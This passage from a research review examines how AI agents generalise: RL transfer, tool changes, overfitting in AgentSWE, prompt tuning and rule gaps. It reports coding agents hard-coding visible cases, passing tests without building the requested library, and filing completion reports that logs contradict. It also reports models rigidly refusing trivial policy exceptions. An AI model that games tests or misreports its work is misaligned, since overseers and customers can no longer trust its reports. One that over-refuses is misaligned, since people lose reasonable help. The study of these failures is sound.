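Further reinforcement learning in one environment then lowered success in others in 16 of 18 comparisons, whereas Xi and colleagues mostly saw small gains. These models' earlier training may explain part of the difference, because it included some of the test environments and the models could forget what they had learned there. It can't explain all of the difference, since the second starting model also got worse at Sokoban, which its earlier training had not included.

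In this study, a good training environment is one that reduces performance less in other environments. To compare environments, Liu and colleagues ranked the trained agents in each test environment and added up each agent's ranks. The table gives the results for the second starting model.

| Training environment | Average description of a state, in characters | Average attempt, in steps | Sum of ranks (lower is better) |
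|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The second column measures how much information the agent has to read before each action. The third roughly measures how much planning a task needs. It counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum, so it reflects how often the model fails as well as how long a solution takes. The two best training environments scored fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needed less planning and ALFWorld gave the agent less to read.

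The realism of the training environment mattered less for transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving objects around rooms, yet the model's success rate in SciWorld was 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, compared with 13.0% after training in the puzzle game Sokoban. Both rates were below the 18.0% it achieved before training.

Another possible explanation is that agents lose more elsewhere when they learn more where they train. Liu and colleagues doubled the training time in Sokoban to check this. The agent's gain there nearly doubled, but its overall rank did not change. Four environments are still too few to establish which properties matter, especially since three of them differ by only two steps in average attempt length. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

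### Adding irrelevant detail

A better test is to change one property and leave the rest of the environment alone. Liu and colleagues did this by adding text to the descriptions the agent reads:

1. Write details that have no bearing on the goal. If the task is to slice an apple, the text might mention that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page.
2. Add them to the descriptions in about half of the training attempts, leaving the goal, the available actions and the reward unchanged.
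3. Increase the amount of added text until the agent's success in the training environment starts to drop noticeably, then stop.

On average, the starting models succeeded 23.2% of the time in other environments. Ordinary training reduced this to 16.4%, while training with irrelevant detail reduced it to 19.2%, so adding the detail prevented about 40% of the loss. Success was higher with the added detail than with ordinary training in 11 of 15 comparisons, lower in 3 and unchanged in 1. Only one of the 15 results with added detail was better than the starting model's.

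For the refund agent, a builder could add old order notes or unrelated account details to the practice tickets. This would take little effort and would weaken any shortcut that depends on tickets containing only relevant information, but it would not teach the agent anything about recalls.

### Reasoning and warm-up training

In the experiments so far, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues switched this off, success in other environments fell in 13 of the 17 comparisons they reported. The second starting model had the largest fall. After training in ALFWorld, it succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

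Tests in the training environment did not reliably show the harm from removing reasoning. One agent succeeded more often in ALFWorld without reasoning (77%) than with it (73%). A builder who tested only there might switch reasoning off to save time and money. The researchers removed reasoning from both training and testing, so the comparison doesn't show at which stage it helped.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had mixed effects, but it did protect skills in the environments it included. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without this fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The WebShop transcripts used for fine-tuning were the model's own attempts, including failures, so the protection didn't depend on expert examples.

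The fine-tuning did not include Sokoban, and it made skill there easier to lose in later training. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, success in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the fine-tuning and barely changed without it, going from 12.5% to 12.8%. Only one environment was left out, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Still, a builder who adds this stage should include as many kinds of task as possible.

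### When familiar tools change

An agent's tools can also change while its job stays the same. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools, which look up details such as phone numbers, coordinates and prices. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning. They replaced real names and phone numbers with invented ones so the model could not answer from memory.

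They then tested four abilities, which they call tiers. Perception is understanding requests and tool descriptions that look different from those in training. Interaction is responding to unexpected results. Reasoning is adapting when the rules or the order of tools change. Internalisation is applying the same method in a new subject area and recognising when a task is impossible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in some of these tests.

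| Tier | What changed | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Nothing | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | The old price tool now does something else, and a new one replaces it | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Interaction | The price tool fails and names a replacement | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Interaction | The price tool returns nothing | 45.8 | 50.0 |
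| Reasoning | The adult discount multiplier changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Reasoning | Tools that ran in one order must run in reverse | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalisation | The subject changes from places to medical facilities | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped most when a tool's description or error message contained the information the agent needed. In one case, a distance tool returned a message that it now required mode 3. The model trained with reinforcement learning repeated the call with mode 3, while the supervised model misinterpreted the message and looked up an unrelated phone number. Lv and colleagues suggest that training only on successful runs had taught the supervised model to continue regardless of what the tool returned.

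Reinforcement learning did not help with every kind of change. The model trained with it lost a third of its accuracy when requests contained irrelevant text, far more than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. Both models lost about half their accuracy when the tools had to run in reverse, even though the new descriptions gave the correct sequence. Similarly, an agent that has always looked up a customer's order before checking their identity might keep doing so after a new policy reverses the two steps.

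Both models also tended to answer questions that tool failures had made impossible to answer. When the distance tool failed and no substitute existed, the supervised model reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres. In one run, the other model acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres, but in other runs it correctly refused. The model refused 12.2% of such questions before any of this training and almost none after supervised fine-tuning.

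The reward helps to explain why reinforcement learning didn't fix this. It was

0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format.

In training, a guess in the right format earned 1 if it was correct and 0.2 if it was wrong. Every training question had an answer, so a refusal in the right format could earn only 0.2. Guessing therefore earned at least as much as refusing, and more when the guess was correct.

Lv and colleagues repeated part of the study with a live mapping service instead of the simulated distance tool, and the main patterns remained. This makes the artificial tools a less likely cause of the failures, although the questions were still simple ones about places.

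### Misleading labels and failed calls

*AgentRobustBench* covers more models but tests each on single requests. It takes its 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and bases its 22 kinds of change on published research or on faults that developers reported in real agent software. The 21 models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and include one closed model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
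|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typing errors or reworded descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Available actions | A decoy tool with the same name as the right one | 10–20 points |
| Information about rewards | A slow or costly tool with "Fast" or "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| Transitions, meaning what happens after an action | The first tool call times out or returns an error | About 30 points |

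In the third row, the labels change but the agent's goal stays the same. Models often choose a tool because its name suggests it is cheap, even when its description lists a higher cost. The small loss in the first row is consistent with the trouble Lv and colleagues found with irrelevant text, because a typing error adds no text for the agent to sort through.

Larger models did better on the unchanged tasks, but their scores did not reliably fall less when the tasks were changed. In the LoopTool family, misleading labels lowered the score by 43 points at 8B and 51 at 32B, and failed calls lowered it by 30 points at 8B and 40 at 32B. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 7 points, so they are weak evidence that larger models lose more. They do suggest that a builder should not count on a larger model to solve the problem.

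### Training on disturbed examples

Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary friction, lighting and other conditions at random, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot has practised. This is called domain randomisation. *AgentRobustBench* applies it to a 3B model. The researchers altered each of about 4,000 training tasks with one of 16 kinds of change, such as a typing error, a decoy tool or a misleading label, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. They left out failed tool calls so that these would remain an unfamiliar kind of problem.

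Accuracy on unchanged tasks stayed at about 64%. The drop in accuracy from misleading labels shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points, and the drop from failed calls shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the training included no failed calls. The drop from decoy tools did not shrink.

A further experiment tested how much training on other kinds of change helps a model handle misleading labels. With ordinary training, the model got 18.8% of the tasks with misleading labels right. Training with only the other kinds of change raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%. Training with only the other kinds therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that came from including misleading labels as well.

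The new model seems to do better on failed calls because it tries again more often, whereas the original often gave up after an error. The benchmark gives full credit for a correct retry. In a shop, however, a refund call that times out may still have gone through, so retrying is not always safe.

Lv and colleagues developed a similar method for supervised fine-tuning. They altered 30% of the training data in three ways:

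- they inserted an unexpected tool result partway through a run, followed by the action that corrects for it;
- they inserted an error with no way around it, followed by a refusal;
- they renamed tools and reworded their descriptions.

The model refused 99.6% of impossible questions, up from 0.2%. It had not learned to refuse everything, because when a familiar tool name had a new function, it lost 4% of its usual accuracy instead of 50%.

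Training on each kind of change mainly improved the corresponding ability. Training only on refusal examples raised the refusal rate to 99.2%, while training on only one of the other two kinds left it at about 2%. The researchers generated the training changes without using the test's specific variations, but both training and test included errors with no workaround. The result shows that a modest number of examples can train an agent to handle a known kind of failure, but it gives less reason to expect a correct refusal when a task is impossible for a new reason.

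### What small open models can show

Researchers can run these experiments only on models they can retrain. With a small open model, they can start two training runs from the same point, change one thing in one of them, and attribute a large difference in the results to that change. Companies rarely allow outsiders to do this with their strongest models, and repeated training at that scale would cost far more.

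The percentages may not apply to leading commercial models. The training experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, some of which could barely do the tasks at first. Leading commercial models have probably been trained in many more environments, so a simulated shop or household may not be new to them. In *AgentRobustBench*, the score of o4-mini, the only closed model tested, fell 33 points with misleading labels and 28 with failed calls, similar to the drops for the open models. Newer and stronger models may do better.

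Results may not generalise even among small models. Training on BabyAI changed the WebShop scores of the 3B and 7B models in opposite directions, although both belong to the same family. Training also involves chance. Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment three times with different random seeds. Averaging eight attempts at each task, as Xi and colleagues did, makes one trained agent's score more precise but doesn't show how much the score would change if the training were repeated. To find out whether training in a simulated shop will help an agent at a clinic, a builder would have to test the trained agent on clinic tasks.

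## What happens when an agent is built against a few visible examples?

A builder can also change an agent without further training, by rewriting its prompt, its tools or the code of its harness. The usual method is to run the agent on a few development cases, fix whatever fails, and repeat until the cases pass. The agent can still fit those cases too closely, even though the model's weights stay the same. For example, a refund agent that keeps failing a ticket about a broken kettle will pass once its prompt says "refund broken kettles", but it may still fail a ticket about a broken toaster.

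### Agents built to order

AgentSWE, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures this problem when coding agents build other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent must build a new agent (Creation). In another ten, it must add abilities to an existing agent product (Editing), and in the other five, it must improve the score of a working starter agent (Optimization).

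The coding agent receives a written requirement that states the goal, interface, constraints and resources. It also gets two development cases for a Creation or Editing task, or 10 to 50 for an Optimization task. One Creation task asks for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. One of its development cases is a four-page, partly scanned note to translate into Chinese. A held-out case is a two-column paper that has a paragraph running across two pages and must be translated into Japanese. The requirement covers both cases.

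Each task then proceeds in four steps:

1. The coding agent submits versions of its work. The benchmark runs them on the development cases and returns scores and feedback. Creation allows ten submissions, and the other two families allow five.
2. The benchmark freezes one version. This is the final workspace in Creation, the last accepted submission in Editing, and the version with the best development score in Optimization.
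3. The frozen agent runs in isolation on held-out cases, six for each Creation or Editing task and 25 to 100 for each Optimization task. All the delivered agents in a family call the same underlying model, so differences in their scores come mainly from their prompts and code.
4. In Creation and Editing, automatic checks called validity gates give zero to a run that crashes, times out or produces no usable output. A language model grades the rest from 0 to 100 against the written requirement. A PDF translation that leaves out a quarter of the text, for example, can score at most 35.

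Optimization uses the original benchmark's own score and reports the share of the remaining gap that the new agent closes:

(new score − starter's score) ÷ (100 − starter's score).

An agent that raises the score from 60 to 70 closes 25% of the gap.

The best of five coding agents averaged 19.1 on Creation and 31.6 on Editing. In Optimization, none closed more than 5% of the gap on average. Eleven Creation runs ended development with a score of 90 or above, but the agents they produced averaged 9.9 on held-out cases. In Optimization, the chosen versions scored 13.1 points higher than their starting versions on development cases but only 1.8 points higher on held-out cases, even though both sets came from the same pool.

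### How agents came to fit the visible cases

When asked to build an agent that answers questions about databases, the coding agent Qwen3.6 hard-coded the two development cases. Its 2,073-line script never calls a language model. It looks for phrases from those cases and runs queries written for them. Its development score rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. On the held-out cases, the script crashed all six times, five of them because it did not recognise the type of request.

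A subtler version appeared on PinchBench, a benchmark of office tasks such as summarising meetings and analysing files. Two coding agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote playbooks of instructions for the kinds of task they had seen, then added code that chose a playbook by keywords in the request.

| Coding agent | Change on 20 visible tasks | Change on 40 held-out tasks | Held-out tasks better / worse / same |
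|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +8.1 points | −15.2 points | 7 / 17 / 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +59.4 points | −15.1 points | 6 / 20 / 14 |

An agent that chooses procedures by keyword can choose the wrong one for an unfamiliar task. In the shop, a rule that matches the word "return" would give the returns procedure to a customer who asks when a sold-out kettle will return to stock. Some of the damage was visible during development. In one round of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's run, the average score rose from 72.8 to 76.5, but one meeting summary fell from 97 to 0 and a spreadsheet task from 99 to 5. Later rounds had lower averages, so the benchmark kept this round as the run's final result.

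The size of the held-out losses is uncertain. If the playbooks made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 7 about 6% of the time, so only the 20-to-6 loss, the second in the table, is significant at the usual 5% level. Wang and colleagues also tested the unchanged starter agent five times on the held-out tasks, and its scores ranged from 21 to 68. The PinchBench agents beat their starters on average in a smaller follow-up, which used a different underlying model and three builds per coding agent.

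The wider pattern does not depend on PinchBench. Wang and colleagues judged from the code and logs that coding agents had fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 Optimization runs and 13 of the 33 Editing runs that delivered anything.

### Agents that do not run

Of the 270 held-out Creation runs that left a trace, 157 (58.1%) failed a validity gate, nearly all because the delivered agent crashed or timed out. Nearly half of these failures came within one second. Typical causes were misread input and attempts to install software in a directory the agent could not write to.

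Overfitting can also cause crashes, as it did with the database script, so the 58.1% doesn't measure broken code alone. Optimization separates overfitting from broken code better because each coding agent starts from an agent that already works. Even then, most of the development gain disappeared on held-out cases.

Code review scores did not distinguish the agents that worked from those that failed. A language model that reviewed the source code gave an average score of 44.2 to the agents that scored zero on held-out cases and 45.8 to the others. These averages exclude Qwen3.6, the weakest coding agent. Some failures raised no error. One Editing delivery, an addition to a tool that documents software, passed every gate but left four of its five required output types empty on every held-out case.

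Other defects were known before delivery. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten Editing runs, the frozen agent still violated a requirement that had been flagged in the development feedback. Overfitting cannot explain those failures, because they also appeared on the visible cases.

### False claims of completion

Wang and colleagues compared the coding agents' final reports with records of the agents' actions. In Creation and Optimization, agents claimed the work was complete in 40 reports, and the records contradicted nine of them. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. A failure on held-out cases did not count as a contradiction, since the agent could not have known about it.

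In one report, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but it had never run that version. One round after both development cases had scored 5 out of 100, Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete and validated.

The delivered agents made similar claims when they ran. In 13 of the 33 Editing deliveries, the agent reported results that its own logs or files contradicted. One said it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but it had never applied the change to the local copy. A customer who relied on these reports would have no reason to run further tests.

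### More examples, a set design and self-testing

Wang and colleagues varied the number of development cases on two Creation tasks, with three builds for each condition. The table shows the mean held-out score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Development cases | PDF translation | Slides from a document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 4.2 (7.2) |
| 2 | 34.3 (6.0) | 33.5 (15.0) |
| 4 | 33.2 (28.8) | 15.2 (1.8) |

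Two examples were far better than none, perhaps because they let the coding agent check whether its program ran at all. The effect of adding two more is unclear because, with three builds and a standard deviation of 28.8, the standard error of the mean is about 17 points.

In another experiment, the instructions prescribed a design for the agent, which left the PDF translation score at about 40 and lowered the slides score from 29.6 to 7.4. Telling the coding agent to write and run its own test cases raised the PDF translation score from 39.2 to 48.9, but that increase is within the normal variation between builds. It barely changed the average slides score but made the three builds more alike.

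Variation between builds makes all these comparisons weak. On one Editing task, three builds by GPT-5.6 Sol under identical conditions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The gap between development and held-out scores was more consistent. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten Creation tasks with 2.5 times as much time per case, the last development score was higher than the held-out score on every task, with averages of 70.3 and 31.5.

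### Passing the tests without building the product

A test suite can cover the requested behaviour and still leave out part of the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The agents had a working original to imitate, and the instructions required them to produce a reusable library, a set of components that other programs could use.

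In six runs, the agents had no access to the researchers' 222 tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests on a demonstration page and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, the agents used the tests in eleven of the twelve runs and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven runs, the demonstration page contained the code for functions such as sorting or column resizing, and the library's version was unused or missing. In one run, the agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, then reported that it had built the components.

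Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing library functions with ones that do nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. The same change to a Claude Opus 4.7 run with an identical score made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Half of the runs with test access included a warning that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. Claude built the requested library in all three runs with the warning, but put some functions in the demonstration page in two of the three runs without it. GPT-5.5 put some functions in the demonstration page in all five runs in which it used the tests, with or without the warning.

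The agents without the tests never built a demonstration page, so they had nowhere else to put the code. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of seeing test results from the effect of having such a page. It also covers only one product and two coding agents.

### Automatic tuning of prompts and harnesses

Prompt optimisers automate the same cycle. A language model reads the failures, edits the prompt and keeps the edit if the score improves. Over repeated edits, the prompt can grow longer and fill with instructions for particular cases, a failure that *TextReg* (2026) calls prompt distributional overfitting.

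*GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a harmful edit to an agent that uses a code-hosting website. After two searches of the public pages failed, the optimiser added an instruction to always check the user's own groups and projects first. The agent then failed a task it had completed in five actions before the edit, but the average score rose, so the edit stayed.

An optimiser may also adopt a rule that is plainly wrong. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a prompt for puzzles about who is telling the truth, in which the correct answer is sometimes "unknown". The optimised prompt in effect banned that answer. This raised the score because the model had often answered "unknown" too early on puzzles it could have solved. The rule would do harm in any set where the correct answer is often "unknown".

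The measured gains from prompt tuning are often moderately smaller on cases that were not used for tuning. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the tuning cases and 5.2 on held-out ones. Twelve improved on the tuning cases, but three of those did slightly worse on the held-out cases.

Results for whole harnesses vary more. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The models played five games with the harness and revised it twice. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward finishing levels in few moves. Over 27 repetitions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on those five games and by 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on twenty others. The two groups of games had nearly equal scores before the revisions,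 so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no average gain from revising the harness on command-line tasks. They used 45 tasks to revise it, 10 to choose a version and 34 to test it, and the average test score was 63.2% before and after. They got much better results when an agent could revise its harness during the game on which it was scored, where the revisions did not have to work on any other game. With Claude Opus 4.8, this raised the average on ARC-AGI-3 from 43.3 to 77.5.

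Some improvements carry over to other models or related tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.4 and then used it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate on held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness tuned on three tasks gained 0.12 on those tasks and 0.06 on others of the same family, but showed no clear gain on unrelated families.

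A harness can also work well on one new game and fail completely on another. Researchers built harnesses around three of the games introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game but left it at 0% on a fifth. Both games were new to the harness builders, so the result supports the view that transfer is unpredictable more than the paper's claim that such harnesses do not transfer to new games.

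### Worked examples and stored lessons

Builders often put examples in a prompt, and these can change how a model approaches a problem. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on science and economics problems, with and without ten examples. Each example showed only the inputs and the answer, and used the same formula as the test problem. In one economics problem, the model derived the correct answer, 1,481.5, from theory when it had no examples, but estimated 1,544.8 from the two nearest examples when it had them.

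Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics but rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in geoscience, because the examples there showed conventions that the model had been getting wrong. Overall accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 71.8%, so a builder who checked only the total would have missed both effects. These were single questions, and an agent that can test its answer might recover.

Evidence on agents is mixed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on household tasks in which it had to put an object somewhere. Success fell from 18% to zero when the example showed an object being both heated and put somewhere, even though this included the step the agent needed. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) found that example runs helped a later model, GPT-4o, even on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps.

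Some agents write their own lessons after each attempt and reuse them. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons from failures often fixed the original task but rarely helped on new ones. Sometimes a lesson left out the condition for using it, as when "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". Even after every incorrect lesson was removed, agents in four of five set-ups did no better on held-out tasks than agents with no lessons.

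Lessons from successful attempts helped more, though they came from a different and easier set of tasks. Such lessons can also mislead an agent. In a case from *STRATA* (2026), an agent retrieved a stored procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. It followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 on a task that an agent without memory solved.

### Why a reused development set gives inflated scores

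Choosing the best of several versions inflates the score even if nobody writes a rule for a particular case. Suppose a builder tries five versions of the refund agent on 20 development tickets, and each version handles 70% of tickets correctly in the long run. Their scores on those 20 tickets will vary by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 82% on average, but it will still get only 70% of new tickets right.

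| Versions tried | Development tickets | Average score of the best version | Its score on new tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 20 | 82% | 70% |
| 10 | 20 | 85% | 70% |
| 5 | 200 | 74% | 70% |

Real versions share much of their code and tend to fail on the same tickets, which reduces the effect. The effect probably still contributed to the Optimization results in AgentSWE. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version solved at most one more development case than the runner-up, and in eight of those runs the two tied.

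The edits can also fit the development cases too closely. Lehmann and Vahdati's main comparison isolates this effect because it always used the final revision rather than the best-scoring one. Development scores still rose 5.6 points more than held-out scores. Choosing the version with the best development score would have raised the held-out gain from 2.8 to 4.5 points, so a development set can help in choosing a version even when its score is a poor estimate of how that version will perform.

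### Keeping a test independent

A held-out set becomes a development set once the builder uses its results to change the agent or choose a version. Builders therefore need separate cases for editing the agent, choosing a version and final testing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used 45 tasks for editing, 10 for choosing and 34 for final testing. A shop can draw a fresh final set from each month's tickets.

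Testing a playbook on new tickets of familiar kinds won't show whether it fails on unfamiliar kinds. The builder can also write test cases for clauses of the written policy that no development case exercises, as AgentSWE does with its held-out cases. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by keeping 110 private games designed to differ from its 25 public ones, and its official leaderboard never reports scores on the public games. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) applies a similar idea during tuning. Each batch mixes tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work on all of them, and the final tests include five other benchmarks.

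Limiting submissions gives a builder fewer versions to choose from. In the refund example, though, cutting the number of versions from ten to five lowers the best score only from 85% to 82%, while using 200 tickets instead of 20 lowers it to 74%. A limit also does little against deliberate hard-coding, since Qwen3.6 needed only ten submissions to bring its database script's score to 99.

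## What does an agent do when its written rules did not foresee the case?

Written rules cover more cases than examples do. A shop that writes "refund any unused item returned within 30 days" doesn't have to give its agent an example for each product. But the people who write rules still foresee only some cases. In a case they missed, the agent might follow the rule literally and get a bad result, make an exception nobody authorised, ask a person, or make something up.

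### Why rules always have gaps

In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy described what he called the qualification problem, which is that fully stating when an action will succeed takes an impractical number of conditions. For a rowboat to cross a river, its oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of more conditions. McCarthy imagines giving someone a puzzle about crossing a river by boat. The person suggests using a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When bridges are excluded, they suggest a helicopter, and they later object to the intended solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

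People usually assume that nothing unusual is in the way unless they have a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy turned this habit into a formal rule, circumscription. Let A(P) stand for the known facts about a property P. Then for any property Φ,

if A(Φ) holds and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P has Φ.

This means that P applies only where the facts require it. Suppose P is "blocks a refund", and the only known fact is that a fraud flag blocks a refund. Let Φ be "is a fraud flag". Φ fits the fact, and every fraud flag blocks a refund, so the agent can conclude that nothing else does. It can then approve a return with no fraud flag without checking for other obstacles. If the shop adds that a legal dispute also blocks a refund, Φ no longer fits the facts and the agent must drop its conclusion. In ordinary logic, new facts never cancel a valid conclusion.

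The method works only if the agent knows all the relevant facts. If nobody mentions the legal dispute, the agent will approve the refund like any other.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a similar gap in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars and buses, but the people who wrote it may never have thought of an electric toy car. They could not have settled that case in advance, partly because they couldn't foresee it and partly because they hadn't decided what they wanted. They had decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars into the park, but not whether it mattered more than children's enjoyment of toy cars. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and argued that somebody has to make a fresh choice when such a case arises.

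*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) separates open texture from two other problems. Open texture can make even a precise term unclear when a new kind of case arises, as when a shop with a rule about unopened boxes starts selling downloads. The first of the other problems is that some terms, such as "reasonable condition", are vague from the start. The second is that clear words can produce a bad result. Hart's critic Lon Fuller gave the example of a rule against sleeping in a railway station, which is meant to stop people from living there but also catches a passenger who dozes off waiting for a late train. An agent might notice an unclear word and ask about it, but it has less reason to stop when the words are clear.

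Economists study this problem under the name "incomplete contracts". A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, but people can't foresee every situation, and writing terms for all the ones they can foresee would cost too much. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares incomplete contracts with the reward functions that researchers write for AI systems, which also leave situations out. Law and shared customs help people fill the gaps in a contract, and the paper proposes building AI that can draw on them too. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible pairs of inputs and outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

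### An early example in medicine

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, asked a doctor about a patient's infection, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that, in its intended use, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on bacterial infections, reacted in two ways to cases its rules did not cover. If a doctor entered a bacterium that was not in its database, it replied "unrecognized response". But if a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before that.

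MYCIN's rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but had no way to represent illness or death. It could therefore detect a name it didn't recognise, but not that its rules left out something relevant. McCarthy adds that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. When an agent issues refunds by itself, there is no person in the physician's role to catch its mistakes.

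A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about cholera and about why shops accept returns. It could still fail to use that information when a written rule conflicts with it.

### People and models faced with the same exceptions

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested this with ten short scenarios. Each pairs a policy with six versions of a request that would break it, for a total of 60 cases. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In another, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was already damaged when it arrived.

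The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people answered each version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same yes-or-no questions.

| Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|
| Buy flour for $10.01 when the limit is $10 | 92.3% |
| Run a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
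| Give food stamps to a family with an income of $151 when the limit is $150 | 79.1% |
| Accept the return of a shirt that arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 10.01 miles away when the limit is 10 | 59.6% |
| Deliver a pizza 25 miles away when the limit is 10 | 9.4% |

The models mostly refused, no matter how small the breach was. OpenAI's o1 refused the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 cases, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

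Models may understand the point of a rule despite these refusals. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), people consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone broke it. For example, wearing brand-new shoes indoors may break the wording of a rule meant to keep the floor clean, but not its purpose. In earlier experiments, models' judgements on such questions correlated very highly with people's. A model might therefore recognise that a torn shirt falls outside the purpose of a returns policy and still refuse the return, although nobody has shown both in the same model on the same case.

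The yes-or-no format probably made the models look more rigid than they would be in use. A person buying flour could phone the friend. GPT-4o suggested telling the friend about the price, but the study counted its answer as a refusal. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

### Attempts to make models more flexible

DiSorbo and colleagues first told four of the models to judge the choice using an ethical framework based on consequences, duties or good character. The models still mostly refused the purchase, and gave reasons that suited the framework. When told to consider consequences, GPT-4o wrote that spending the extra cent could upset the friend. When told to consider character, it called the purchase a minor breach of integrity.

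To compare the other methods, the researchers measured how far a model was from the human answers:

gap = average of |model's refusal rate − people's refusal rate| over the cases.

Prompting GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced its gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on people's answers worked much better. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each scenario, using either yes-or-no answers or answers with explanations.

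| Training | GPT-4o gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

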